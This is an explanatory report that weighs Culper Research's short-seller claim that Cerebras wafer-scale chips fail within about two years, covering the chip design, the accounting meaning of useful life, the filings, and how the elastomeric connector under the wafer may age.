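# Culper Research's claim that Cerebras chips wear out early

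## What is a Cerebras wafer-scale chip, and what does its service life mean?

Cerebras Systems, a company in Sunnyvale, California, designs processors for artificial intelligence and builds computers around them. Its processors are by far the largest on the market. Each is a square about 21.5 centimetres on a side, while an ordinary processor is about the size of a large postage stamp. Engineers call it a wafer-scale chip because it takes up nearly all of a wafer, the silicon disc that a chip factory would normally cut into dozens of pieces. EconoTimes' *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems* (2026) reported that on 28 October 2026 the investment firm Culper Research disclosed a bet against Cerebras shares. According to ServerNews' *Culper Research* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, Culper alleges that the chips fail after about two years of use, sooner than the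 company has led investors to believe. Whether that is right depends partly on how the machines are put together and partly on what "life" means, because people use the word for at least four different lengths of time.

### A wafer left whole

Factories make many chips together on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer, one rectangle after another. It can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once, according to Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) in *Cerebras*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each rectangle is a die, and empty lanes run between the dies. A saw then cuts along these lanes to make each die a separate chip, as the blog post *Cerebras Systems and the Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) explains. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) counts 72 whole dies per wafer at the size of Nvidia's H100,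 a widely used AI processor.

Cerebras does not have its wafers cut into separate chips. Its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, runs wires across the gaps where the wafer would normally be cut, so that 84 identical dies in a 12 by 7 grid work as one processor. The current design, the WSE-3, is the third generation of the company's Wafer-Scale Engine. Cerebras says in the prospectus for its share sale that the WSE-3 has 4 trillion transistors, 44 gigabytes of memory and 900,000 cores, the small units that each do their own arithmetic. Nvidia's B200, which came after the H100, has 208 billion transistors in a package of two chips.

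The CS-3 is the complete machine built around one WSE-3, including its power supply and cooling. Published figures for its power draw are slightly inconsistent. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) gives 23 kilowatts for the whole machine, but the earlier SemiAnalysis article gives 25 kilowatts for the wafer alone. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* also gives 23 kilowatts as the maximum for the previous machine, the CS-2. By any of these figures, more than 20 kilowatts go into a piece of silicon smaller than a sheet of office paper, which turns all of it into heat.

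Cerebras builds wafer-scale chips for speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the machine must move all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory to the cores, and it cannot begin the next token until it has finished the last. How fast an answer appears therefore depends largely on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travel from memory to the cores. GPUs, the processors that Nvidia sells, keep most of their memory on separate chips beside the processor, while Cerebras puts memory next to every core on the same silicon.

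The prospectus gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes and must all be moved for every word. Cerebras says the WSE-3 has a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, 2,625 times that of a B200 package, which implies 8 terabytes per second for the B200. At those rates, moving all the weights once would take about 17 thousandths of a second on the B200 and about 7 millionths of a second on the WSE-3.

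Users see a much smaller gain than 2,625-fold. Cerebras claims to be "up to 15 times" faster than GPUs, and its best example is Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model that ran at 2,457 tokens per second on Cerebras machines and at 164 on the fastest of four rival cloud services. Once memory is this fast, other delays presumably limit the speed. The model's weights also take up 140 gigabytes, more than the 44 that fit on one chip. Chieng (2026) says in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* that models with a trillion weights need terabytes, and describes how the company splits them across many wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that one model with 1.6 trillion weights, handling very long texts, needs at least about 20 systems, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once.

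Each wafer in such a group holds a different part of the model, so when one fails, the group stops until a spare takes over. If an operator runs 40 machines and replaces each one when it fails, there will be a failure about every 46 days if the machines last five years on average, or about every 18 days if they last two.

### From the cold plate to the power supply

At the centre of a CS-3 is a stack that Cerebras calls the "engine block". Going by the description that Xie and colleagues gave in May 2026, its layers run in this order:

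1. The cold plate, a slab of copper with fine channels for the coolant. Its polished face presses against the wafer but can slide across it.
2. The wafer itself.
3. The connector, a flexible layer that carries current between the wafer and the circuit board.
4. The circuit board.
5. The power modules, on the far side of the board. There are 84 of them, one behind each die, and they turn a 12-volt supply into the roughly one volt that the cores need.

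The chip's size also explains this unusual arrangement. Current that entered a 21.5-centimetre chip at its edges would lose too much voltage on the way to the middle, so the CS-3 feeds power "straight into the face of the wafer", according to Cerebras' product page, *CS-3 System*. At one volt, 25 kilowatts is about 25,000 amperes, and that current has to cross the connector. The connector also has to absorb the difference in how much the silicon and the circuit board expand as they warm up (a thermal expansion mismatch). Much of Culper's case depends on this layer.

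Cerebras says that the CS-3's power supplies and cooling have spares built in and that technicians can swap them while the machine runs. It does not say the same of the wafer or the connector. Xie and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the company was working on "the operational difficulty of swapping wafer trays in the field". Its newest machine, the CS-4, should make swaps easier. According to Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, the CS-4 holds three wafers, each in a self-contained unit that slides into the rack with its own cooling and power conversion. Cerebras also says there that each wafer gets twice as much power as before. The silicon is still the WSE-3, under the name WSE-3 Turbo, so any weakness that comes from heat or current would be tested harder in the CS-4 than in the CS-3.

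### Spare cores

Every wafer has manufacturing flaws. A flaw on an ordinary wafer spoils all or part of one die, and the other dies can still be sold, but a flaw on a wafer-scale chip could ruin the whole chip. IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras’s Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning’s Speed Barrier* recounts that an earlier attempt at such chips, by computer designer Gene Amdahl's company Trilogy, had no way of coping with manufacturing errors.

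Cerebras handles manufacturing defects by making the cores tiny and building more than it needs. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are switched on. The company assumes one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, or about 46 on a whole wafer. Each core measures 0.05 square millimetres, so if each defect disables one core, the wafer loses little more than 2 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, 72 dies of the H100's size would lose about 361 square millimetres, because each H100 core is over a hundred times larger. Cerebras admits that this somewhat overstates the H100's losses. Spare links in the wafer's wiring route data around a defective core, and a working core nearby replaces it. Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer from TSMC ends up good enough to use in a machine.

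This does not prove that the chips last long. Spare cores deal with small, scattered flaws, most of which the maker finds before the machine ships. They may also help later. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*, the company's current chip page, mentions a "fail-in-place" design, though in a discussion of manufacturing flaws. But spare cores need power to work. Each of the 84 power modules sits behind a block of roughly 11,500 cores. If one block lost its supply and its neighbours could not make up for it, all of those cores would stop working at once. Cerebras concedes that a cluster of defects can overwhelm the spares and disable a whole chip.

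### Four meanings of a chip's life

Physical service life is the time a machine works before it fails for good or is no longer worth repairing. If a pump dies, a technician can replace it and the machine's service life continues. A ruined wafer ends the chip's life, but the machine may remain usable if the owner can get a new wafer installed at an acceptable price. Culper's allegation is about service life, and only records of machines in use can settle it.

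Useful life is an accounting term for how many years a company expects its equipment to serve. The company spreads the purchase price over those years, and the share it charges against each year's profit is called depreciation. The estimate should bear some relation to how long the machines really last, but managers make it in advance, often for a whole class of equipment. ServerNews reports that Cerebras, in preliminary documents for its share listing, described its chips as able to work for three to five years, and contrasts this with Culper's much lower figure. Cerebras's range looks more like an accounting estimate than an engineering guarantee. If so, the two figures measure different things. The comparison still matters somewhat, because a company that expected its machines to fail after two years should not spread their cost over five.

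The warranty is the period in which the seller repairs or replaces a faulty machine at its own expense. Levi & Korsinsky's *CBRS SHAREHOLDER INVESTIGATION* (2026), a notice from a law firm looking for shareholders to represent, cites a June 2024 draft filing in which Cerebras gave its warranty as one to two years. This is weak evidence of when the chips fail, because sellers of all kinds of goods set warranties shorter than they expect the goods to last. If a warranty covered a product's whole life, the seller would have to replace nearly every unit it sold.

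Finally, a working machine can stop being worth the electricity it uses. SemiAnalysis expects the CS-4 to do about twice as much work per wafer as the CS-3 at about the same cost, and says Cerebras aims to double speed every year. At that pace, a new machine would be eight times as fast as a three-year-old one. Progress has been slower so far. Cerebras announced the CS-3 in March 2024 and the CS-4 in August 2026, so that doubling took nearly two and a half years. The SemiAnalysis article on the CS-4 also mentions in passing, without evidence, a "5+ year lifespan" for such AI systems.

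A hypothetical machine shows how much the four can differ. A firm buys it in January 2027 for $1 million, with a one-year warranty. The firm's accountants give it a useful life of four years, so they charge $250,000 a year against profit. In the middle of 2029 the connection under the wafer fails, and a repair would cost more than the machine could still earn. Its service life was two and a half years. The warranty ran out eighteen months earlier, so the firm bears the loss and must charge the remaining $375,000 at once. If the accountants had foreseen this, they would have charged $400,000 a year from the start, and the firm would have reported $150,000 less profit in each of the first two full years.

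Now suppose that nothing breaks. In January 2030 a new machine comes out that does the same work for less than the old one costs in power and floor space, so the firm switches the old one off. The firm still has $250,000 to write off, and the four-year estimate was again too long. But the hardware was sound and might have run until 2035. The accounts show a write-off in both cases, and a reader could not tell from its size whether a chip had worn out.

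### What Cerebras sells, and how a short sale pays

Cerebras sells machines for customers to run on their own premises, and it sells computing time on machines that it runs itself. According to its prospectus, it had revenue of $510 million in 2025, of which $358 million came from hardware and $152 million from cloud and other services. It expects services to make up a much larger share of revenue because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has agreed to a deal worth more than $20 billion for Cerebras computing capacity. More of the cost of early chip failures would then fall on Cerebras, because customers who buy machines bear that cost themselves once the warranty ends. Cerebras spent $383 million on property and equipment in 2025, mostly on systems for its cloud service, up from $23 million the year before.

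Cerebras went public in May 2026, selling 30 million shares at $185 each and raising $5.55 billion before fees. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 14 May and closed 68% higher that day, according to the blog post *Cerebras* (2026). The listing made it practical for outsiders to bet against the company.

The usual way to profit from a falling share price is a short sale. The short seller borrows shares, sells them at once, and must later buy the same number back to return them. Suppose the seller borrows 100 shares and sells them at $200 each, for $20,000. If the price drops to $180, buying them back costs $18,000, and the seller keeps $2,000, less the fee for borrowing. If the price rises to $250 instead, buying them back costs $25,000, and the seller loses $5,000. The possible loss has no limit because there is no limit to how high a share price can go. Some short sellers research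 a company, take their position and then publish their findings, hoping that other investors will sell too. If the price falls, they profit whether or not the research was right.

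## What did Culper Research allege, and how did Cerebras answer?

On 28 October 2026, Culper Research published a report on Cerebras and announced its short position in a post on X. Culper is a small investment firm, according to CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties* (2026), and had published a report on Nvidia in May.

The details of Culper's report on Cerebras come from second-hand accounts. ServerNews retells, in Russian, an article from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Investigation* (2026) is a law firm's notice to shareholders, like the one from Levi & Korsinsky. Both firms are looking for clients who lost money on the shares, so they have a reason to state the allegations strongly. The accounts agree on the outline of Culper's argument but not on all the numbers.

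Culper's argument starts with the thermal expansion mismatch that the connector under the wafer has to absorb. Cerebras says it solved this problem with its own material. Culper says the material is an old product from another company and that Cerebras has probably not solved the problem in hardware. Instead, Culper alleges, Cerebras never lets the chips cool down. When the chips have no work, they run dummy operations, calculations with no useful result, which keep them near full power around the clock. Culper says this wears them out within about two years.

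These claims are more independent than they look. Cerebras could have bought the connector from someone else and still have chips that last ten years. The chips could also fail after two years for some reason that has nothing to do with how they idle. The evidence for each claim is different too:

| Culper's claim | Evidence, as the second-hand accounts give it | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
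| The chips fail after about two years | Users who said their systems failed earlier than expected; no number given | Only with failure records from Cerebras or its customers |
| Cerebras bought in the connector material | One Cerebras employee, on who supplies it | Yes, with a machine to take apart or the supplier's confirmation |
| Idle chips run dummy operations so that they do not cool and crack | Idle power draw of 70% of peak for the CS-2 and 80% for the CS-3; no source given | The power draw, yes, with a machine and a meter; the reason for it, hardly |
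| Running this way shortens the chips' lives | Culper's own reasoning, and the same user reports | Not without comparing machines run in different ways |
| A longer useful life in the filings raised profit margins | Cerebras's draft and final filings | The change, yes; the effect on margins, roughly |

### "About two years"

Both law firms give the alleged life of the chips as 1.5 to 2.5 years, while ServerNews gives 1.4 to 2.3. The ServerNews figures match the law firms' when rounded to the nearest half year, so someone may have rounded Culper's numbers, though that is a guess. ServerNews may also have got the figures wrong, since it gets at least one other number wrong, dating the chipmaker AMD's purchase of SeaMicro, Feldman's previous company, to 2021 instead of 2012. The difference hardly matters for judging the claim, because both ranges centre on roughly two years.

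The accounts differ on what the range describes, which matters more. Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman call it the "actual functional field lifespan" of the wafers, which seems to describe most or all of them. Levi & Korsinsky write that the processors "could fail" within that time, which would be true even if only a few did. The accounts also don't make clear what counts as a failure. A cracked wafer can't be used again, but a technician might be able to replace a worn connector and keep using the same wafer.

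The only evidence of early failure that ServerNews mentions is users' accounts, and ServerNews does not give the number of users or machines. Such accounts cannot establish an average life. If machines failed at random, at a steady rate, and lasted five years on average, about 33 in every 100 would fail within the first two years. If they lasted two years on average, about 63 would. An investigator looking for customers with a machine that failed within two years would find some in either case, and customers whose machines still work have less reason to talk to a short seller. To tell the two cases apart, Culper would need to know how many machines those users had bought and how many were still running.

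"Earlier than expected" is also vague. A customer who expected a machine to last five years could truthfully use the phrase if it failed after four.

### The connector

Culper disputes a claim that Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, has made for years. According to ServerNews, Feldman said in a 2018 interview on Medium that Cerebras had solved a 75-year-old problem by inventing a material and using it to make a connector that could compensate for the wafer's thermal expansion. Culper says the material is a forty-year-old product developed by Paricon Technologies.

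On this point Culper cites one Cerebras employee, whom ServerNews does not name. The employee reportedly said that an outside manufacturer supplies the material. That is compatible with Feldman's account, because companies often design a part and have another company make it. Culper goes further and says that the material is an existing Paricon product, but ServerNews does not report what evidence Culper has for this. It should be possible to settle the question, because Paricon knows what it sells and to whom, and a laboratory could compare Paricon's product with the material in a connector from a scrapped machine.

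If Culper is right about Paricon, Feldman overstated what Cerebras invented. Investors may care about that, but it does not show how long the connector lasts. A material used for forty years might even be the safer choice, if earlier users put it under similar strain. Culper also claims that Cerebras probably never solved the expansion problem in hardware, but ServerNews reports no measurement or test of the connector to support this.

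### Idle chips

The idle power figures are the most concrete technical evidence in the accounts. ServerNews reports Culper's claim that an idle CS-2 draws 70% of its peak power and an idle CS-3 draws 80%. At a peak of 23 kilowatts for each machine, that would be about 16 kilowatts for the CS-2 and 18 for the CS-3. ServerNews does not say whether Culper got the percentages from a document, a customer or its own measurements. But any customer with a machine on its premises could check them in an afternoon, so Culper would have taken a risk by inventing them.

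Culper alleges that Cerebras runs dummy operations to prevent the wafers "from cooling down and fracturing", according to Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman. A power meter would not show whether that is why the draw is so high. Every large chip uses some power when idle, and the dummy operations could have other purposes, such as sparing the power supply sudden jumps in demand. Proof of the motive would have to come from Cerebras's engineers or their design documents. The one employee in ServerNews's account speaks about the connector's supplier, not about the motive.

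Culper then argues that constantly running near peak power degrades the chips quickly. But it also alleges that Cerebras runs dummy operations to keep the wafers from cracking. If they do prevent cracking, a Cerebras chip that stopped running them would fail sooner. Culper's position must therefore be that Cerebras accepts gradual damage to avoid sudden damage, and that a chip without the expansion problem would outlast a Cerebras chip with or without dummy operations. This position is coherent, but the user reports don't specifically support it, because a machine that failed early could have failed for any reason.

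### The filings

Culper's accounting claim is the easiest to check, because US regulators publish a company's draft filings once it goes ahead with its listing. Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman say that Cerebras assumed a useful life of 1.5 to 3 years for its data centre equipment in early draft filings, and 3 to 5 years in the final registration documents for the share sale. ServerNews mentions only the 3-to-5-year range and says it appeared in "preliminary" documents. These accounts may not conflict, since everything a company files before its shares start trading is preliminary in some sense.

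A longer useful life lowers yearly depreciation. Moving from the midpoint of the first range (2.25 years) to the midpoint of the second (4 years) would cut the yearly charge by 44%. Lower depreciation raises gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. Culper alleges that the change inflated the margins Cerebras reported for the first half of the year.

The filings cannot prove that the estimate was "inflated". Cerebras might have lengthened it because its machines were lasting longer than it had first assumed. Still, the earlier range is very close to the life that Culper alleges. Cerebras's accountants may once have expected the machines to fail that early, or they may equally have expected better machines to make them obsolete.

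Culper also pointed out that nearly all the founders, and many other key employees, had worked at SeaMicro. Feldman left less than three years after AMD bought the company, and AMD wrote off $76 million and closed the business. One unsuccessful acquisition is at most weak evidence about how far an investor should trust Feldman's promises, and it is not evidence about the wafers.

### Cerebras's answer

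No reply from Cerebras to Culper's report has turned up, either a general denial or an answer to any single claim. Cerebras may well have replied somewhere, so the lack of a known reply is no reason to think it conceded anything.

Cerebras had an obvious chance to reply on 12 November, when it published its third-quarter results and Feldman took questions from analysts. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that adjusted revenue rose 70% from a year earlier, to $230.9 million. The remarks Wheatley reports from Feldman are about business. Feldman said that long waits for GPUs were creating an opening for Cerebras, that much of the company's $26 billion order backlog came from its deal with OpenAI, and that the company was looking at ways to raise money.

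Cerebras's good results do not answer Culper's claim, even indirectly. Cerebras announced Microsoft as a new customer that day, and a company of that size would presumably look into a supplier's failure rates. But Feldman said that the two companies had signed the agreement a month earlier, about two weeks before Culper published, so Microsoft cannot have been responding to the report. The $26 billion figure also predates the report, since it is for the end of September. Wheatley also reports an adjusted operating margin of -14%, better than the -24% that Cerebras had forecast, but any such margin depends partly on the useful life that Culper disputes.

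Levi & Korsinsky quote three of the statements Cerebras made about durability before the report came out. In a draft filing of June 2024, the company called its way of packaging the wafer "designed to enable reliable and high performance in all workload scenarios". Taken literally, that includes the swings between full load and idle that Culper considers dangerous, but it describes a design goal rather than how the machines have held up. On an earnings call on 23 June 2026, Feldman said that the problems of thermal expansion, power delivery and cooling were "solved years ago". On its face, this contradicts Culper's view of the connector, but the quoted remark doesn't explain how Cerebras solved the problems, and a company that kept its chips permanently hot might also call them solved.

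The third statement comes closest to data. On the call of 12 August, Feldman said that "it takes millions of system hours of production hardening" to reach the reliability that the largest customers demand. Even if Cerebras has logged that many hours, the total doesn't show how long one machine lasts. A thousand machines running for twelve weeks would add up to about two million hours, but none would have run for close to two years.

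## Who made the connector under the wafer, and can it absorb the expansion?

Culper says that Cerebras probably never solved the expansion problem in hardware. Some arithmetic gives the size of that problem. The connector that has to absorb the expansion is a rubbery sheet, probably about as thick as a piece of paper. Good but indirect evidence supports Culper's claim that the sheet came from Paricon Technologies. The sheet evidently works when new, but it is much harder to say how long it keeps working.

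### How far the edge moves

A material's coefficient of thermal expansion is the fraction of its length that it gains for each degree of warming. Silicon gains about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius. A circuit board, which consists mostly of glass fibre, resin and copper, gains about 16 millionths. If a wafer lies on a board and their centres stay together, any other point on the wafer shifts against the board beneath it by this amount:

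relative movement = difference in coefficients × distance from the centre × rise in temperature

The edge of a Cerebras wafer is 107.5 millimetres from the centre. If wafer and board both warm by 50 degrees, the result is

(16 − 2.6) × 10⁻⁶ × 107.5 mm × 50 ≈ 0.072 mm,

or 72 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The edge of an ordinary chip 25 millimetres wide would move about 8 micrometres. The corners of the wafer are farther out than the edges and would move about 102.

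The 50-degree figure is an assumption, and the movement shrinks in proportion if the real figure is lower. A 10-degree change would move the edge by only 14 micrometres. The calculation also assumes that the wafer and board get equally hot, which they probably don't. The wafer produces most of the heat but lies against a cold plate, while the power modules warm the board from the other side. If the wafer warmed by 50 degrees and the board by 30, the edge would move about 38 micrometres relative to the board. When a machine starts up, the wafer presumably warms first, so its edge would move up to 14 micrometres outwards over the still-cold board. The board would then warm and expand more than the wafer, so a single start could rub the contacts in both directions.

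The notes to an episode of Semi Doped, a podcast about the chip industry, give the wafer's own expansion as a tenth of a millimetre. Silicon would have to warm by about 180 degrees to grow that much across the width of the wafer. The figure makes more sense as the movement between the wafer and the board, which would roughly match the calculation.

Manufacturers usually attach a chip to whatever lies beneath it with microbumps, which are tiny beads of solder. A shift of 72 micrometres is only about the width of a human hair, but if a bump is a tenth of a millimetre tall, that shift pushes its top out of line by nearly three-quarters of its height. Solder cracks if it is bent back and forth often enough. A small chip moves so little that its bumps can flex and spring back, and its maker can also choose a board material that expands more like silicon. According to Cerebras' patent *Apparatus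 and method for securing substrates with varying coefficients of thermal expansion*, neither remedy works for a chip of this size, because the bumps would crack and no available board material matches silicon closely enough.

### A sheet that gives way

Cerebras's solution in the patent is an elastomeric connector, a thin rubbery sheet filled with metal paths. The patent's family goes back to two applications filed on 24 July 2017. The first patent in the family came out in November 2019 and lists Cerebras as the owner and its co-founder Jean-Philippe Fricker as the inventor.

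Small metal elements are scattered through the sheet. Before assembly they hardly touch, so little or no current can pass. The assembler places the sheet between the metal pads on the wafer and the matching pads on the board, then squeezes the stack. The pressure pushes the elements together into chains, each running from a pad on the wafer to the pad opposite. The rubber between the chains keeps current from leaking sideways.

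When the board expands, it pulls the lower end of each chain outwards while the upper end stays with the wafer. The pressure has already bent the chains into slight arcs. As the two ends move apart, the arcs change shape and the rounded elements slide over one another while staying in contact. When the machine cools, the rubber springs back. In 2017, Cerebras considered straight wires, which would be simpler, but preferred rounded elements, partly because the flat ends of wires could erode the pads.

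The patent's claims cover an assembly of a large chip, a board, and a compliant connector between them that deforms as they expand. They do not cover the rubber's formula, so Cerebras could own the patent and still buy the rubber sheet from another company.

Sheets of this kind are much older than Cerebras. *Elastomeric area array interposer*, an IBM patent by Beaman from around 1990, described rubber with fine wires or metal columns running through it as an existing way to connect circuits. Engineers liked it for testing because the rubber springs back and can be reused. Its main weakness, according to Beaman, was that a large sheet is not equally springy everywhere, so some contacts get too little pressure and conduct badly or not at all. Beaman proposed cutting slots into the rubber with a laser so that each wire could move on its own. This problem is especially relevant to a Cerebras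 wafer, which is about as large as a chip can be.

### Paricon's connector for a 215-millimetre wafer

The best public support for Culper's claim about the supplier comes from Paricon. Nelson's 2020 poster for the chip-testing conference TestConX, *Developing a wafer connector with 200,000 interconnection pads*, describes a connector that Paricon had made for a square wafer 215 millimetres on a side, but does not name the customer.

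The connector was a sheet of PariPoser, Paricon's name for its conductive rubber, stretched taut in a thin aluminium frame. The sheet was 0.11 millimetres thick and made of 90% silicone and 10% metal. The metal consisted of more than 30 million silver-plated nickel particles, each 20 to 25 micrometres across. Paricon had used a magnetic field to line them up into over 4 million columns, about 20 for each of the wafer's 200,000-odd pads. The specification called for 20,000 amperes at 0.8 volts, for use in a data centre.

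Cerebras had unveiled its first wafer-scale chip nine months earlier, in August 2019. The table compares Nelson's figures with the patent and with coverage of that chip in AIwire's *AI Supercomputer-on-a-Wafer Debuted by Cerebras* (2019) and ServeTheHome's *Our Interview with Andrew Feldman CEO of Cerebras Systems* (early 2020).

| | Paricon's connector | Cerebras's first chip |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the wafer | 215 mm × 215 mm, or 46,225 square millimetres | 46,225 square millimetres (AIwire) |
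| Power | 20,000 amperes at 0.8 volts, or 16 kilowatts | 14 to 15 kilowatts, an outside estimate (AIwire) |
| How current crosses | Columns of metal particles in silicone, under pressure | Chains of metal elements in a rubbery sheet, under pressure (Cerebras's patent) |
| Number of connections | More than 200,000 pads | About 1 million "power delivery posts" (ServeTheHome) |

The areas match to the square millimetre, and it is hard to think of another company that wanted to feed 16 kilowatts into a wafer of this size in a data centre in 2020. The numbers of connections differ, but the figure of a million comes from a question that ServeTheHome put to Feldman, and a "post" may not be the same thing as a pad.

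The link between Paricon and Cerebras is still an inference. Nelson's poster shows that Paricon delivered such a connector, but Cerebras might have tried it and then chosen something else. Cerebras might also have wanted the sheet for the whole-wafer test equipment that Feldman told AIwire the company had to invent. But the connector was specified for use in a data centre, where wafers are rarely tested.

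Culper is probably right about who made the material, at least for the early machines. The poster does not establish the material's age, but Beaman's patent makes Culper's figure of forty years plausible for the general type. Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman's summary of Culper's report also describes the material as an "off-the-shelf product", which fits the rubber better than the finished connector. Nelson lists several problems Paricon had to solve for this one order. The particles had to line up over an unusually large area. The sheet needed holes to match those in the wafer, and the holes made the sheet stretch unevenly. The frame had to be thin without warping like "a potato chip".

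Cerebras has the stronger claim to having invented the assembly. Its patent applications predate the poster by almost three years, and the assembly has to hold the wafer flat, line up 200,000 pads and press on all of them evenly, which a sheet of rubber does not do by itself. Xie and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Cerebras had to build the connector, the cold plate and the assembly tools "from scratch". Nothing contradicts this for the tools and the cold plate, but "from scratch" looks too strong for the connector if the rubber came from Paricon.

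### Seventy-five years

Feldman's public claims about the material are stronger than the patent's. In August 2019, AIwire reported that Cerebras "invented a material and a new type of connector" to absorb some of the difference in expansion. A few months later Feldman told ServeTheHome, "We've invented materials that allow us to mitigate some of the challenges", though he also acknowledged that the work "took collaboration with vendors". If the material was PariPoser, AIwire was wrong to say that Cerebras invented it. Feldman might reply that Cerebras specified a new version of it, or that the claim referred to a different material elsewhere in the stack.

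Cerebras also had a reason not to name its suppliers. TBPN Digest's *NVIDIA spent $20B to buy the #2 inference player* (2026), a summary of a January interview with Feldman, reports that the company divides its manufacturing so that no single supplier sees how all the steps fit together. It relies on trade secrets for methods that an outsider could not easily detect. This secrecy would explain why Cerebras did not say who makes its rubber, but it would not explain a claim to have invented the supplier's product.

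The "75-year" problem is a separate matter, although ServerNews treats the two as one. The 2018 Medium interview that ServerNews cites could not be found, and the date looks doubtful. Cerebras did not unveil its chip until August 2019, when Feldman told AIwire that "in the past 60 years, nobody could make one of these". In early 2020 he told ServeTheHome it was 70 years. The figure of 75 appears in 2026, in TBPN Digest's summary and in Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary*. It would also be an odd number to choose in 2018, because 75 years earlier was 1943, before anyone had built a transistor.

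In the prospectus, the "75-year-old compute industry problem" is wafer-scale integration, which includes making a chip of this size, getting enough working ones, powering it and cooling it. That is a much broader problem than the connector. TBPN Digest ties the number to manufacturing yield, the share of chips that come out usable. Cerebras solved the yield problem with spare cores, and nobody seriously disputes that. Evidence that the rubber was old therefore doesn't disprove the 75-year claim.

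Feldman's "solved years ago" remark of June 2026 covers expansion. It also covers yield and the wiring between dies, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Feldman gave AIwire nearly the same list in August 2019, before Cerebras made its first customer shipment. Datacenter Dynamics' *At 15kW, wafer-scale AI prototype will need revolutionary cooling too* reported the same month that Cerebras said it had solutions for packaging, cooling and thermal expansion.

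In 2019 "solved" can only have meant that the machine worked, because no customer had yet owned one. Cerebras has shown that its machines run, and each of them has heated up from cold at least once without losing its connections. By June 2026 the company had years of failure records and could have meant something more by the word, but Feldman did not mention any of those records.

### How a rubber connector ages

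A connector like this depends on pressure, but Nelson says each contact is compressed by only 30 micrometres, a bit more than a quarter of the sheet's thickness. If the board bowed by 10 micrometres in one place, the contacts there would lose a third of their compression. Nelson lists keeping the pressure even over the whole surface as one of the challenges, as Beaman did about thirty years earlier.

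The pressure also falls over time. Rubber that stays squashed for years slowly stops pushing back, an effect engineers call compression set, and heat speeds this up. Cerebras's cooling should help, because according to Xie and colleagues the coolant reaches the wafer assembly at about 21 degrees, while Nvidia's comparable system accepts coolant as warm as 45. But the sheet is on the opposite side of the wafer from the cold plate, so it must be warmer than the coolant. Cerebras has not published the sheet's temperature.

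Rubber contacts have higher electrical resistance when they are under less pressure. Kimn and Kim (2024), in *Next Generation Elastomer Socket and Interposer*, measured this on conventional rubber contacts 1.5 millimetres thick. A contact's resistance was 130 milliohms when compressed by 0.2 millimetres and 240 milliohms when compressed by 0.1 millimetres. Paricon's sheet is much thinner, so these values don't apply to it, but its resistance should also rise as the pressure falls.

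Nelson's specification allows a rough estimate of how much resistance a wafer could tolerate. Suppose that half the 200,000 pads bring current in and the other half take it out. Each then carries 0.2 amperes. At the specified limit of 20 milliohms, the connections in and out together lose 8 thousandths of a volt, or 1% of the 0.8 volts, and the whole sheet gives off 160 watts. If aging raised the resistance tenfold, the loss would be 10% of the voltage, and 1,600 watts would heat the rubber. A processor that gets 10% less voltage than it needs makes errors or has to slow down. Long before that, the power modules could compensate by supplying a slightly higher voltage, but this would produce more heat.

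A few bad contacts would hardly affect power delivery. Each of the 84 dies has about 2,400 pads above or below it, and current that cannot pass through one contact flows through others. Contacts that carry data may have no such backup. A connector that aged evenly might therefore show signs of wear long before it failed, while one that lost pressure in a single spot could suddenly disable part of the wafer.

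The sliding is a further source of wear, though it may be less harmful than it sounds. If the sheet is 0.11 millimetres thick and the edge of the wafer moves 0.072 millimetres, the rubber there has to lean sideways by about two-thirds of its thickness unless it slips. Soft silicone can stretch further than this without tearing. The pads should stay in line, since neighbouring ones are 0.45 millimetres apart, more than six times the movement. A little rubbing even helps by clearing away oxide, and Beaman slanted the wires in one version so that they would scrape about 50 micrometres across the pads for this purpose. But that was for connecting a circuit a few times, and thousands of scrapes could wear through the silver on the particles or the metal on the pads.

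The existing test results come from test sockets, which are used differently. Kimn and Kim list lost particles, rising resistance and damage to the top of the rubber as the ways these sockets wear out. In one test, a conventional pad was visibly damaged after 300,000 presses. A factory presses a new chip into a socket every few seconds or minutes, whereas Cerebras clamps a wafer once and leaves it. A machine switched off and on every day for five years would go through about 1,800 full heating cycles. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to Cerebras, because a chip also warms and cools as its workload changes. If the load rose and fell every ten minutes, there would be over 50,000 smaller cycles a year, unless dummy operations kept the temperature level. Kimn and Kim were also presenting a newer type of contact, which gave them a reason to show the old one at its worst.

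None of this evidence shows whether the connector lasts two years or ten. Finding out would take an endurance test of a large sheet under constant pressure and changing temperature, or resistance measurements from machines that have run for several years. Cerebras surely has such data, and Paricon may, but neither seems to have published any.

The connector's design counts against one part of Culper's story, that wafers fracture when they cool. A board can crack a wafer only if it can pull on it, and the silicone rubber is meant to keep that pull weak. The wafer could still fracture if the silicone hardens with age, or if it sticks to the wafer in some places and slips in others. But such a connector seems more likely to fail by losing contact.

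### From the CS-3 to the CS-4

The poster is from 2020, when Cerebras was selling its first machine, the CS-1. The current CS-3 still uses a connector of this type. Xie and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the WSE-3 connects to its board "via an elastomer socket". They did not name the supplier, so Cerebras may have changed suppliers or had the material reformulated since 2020.

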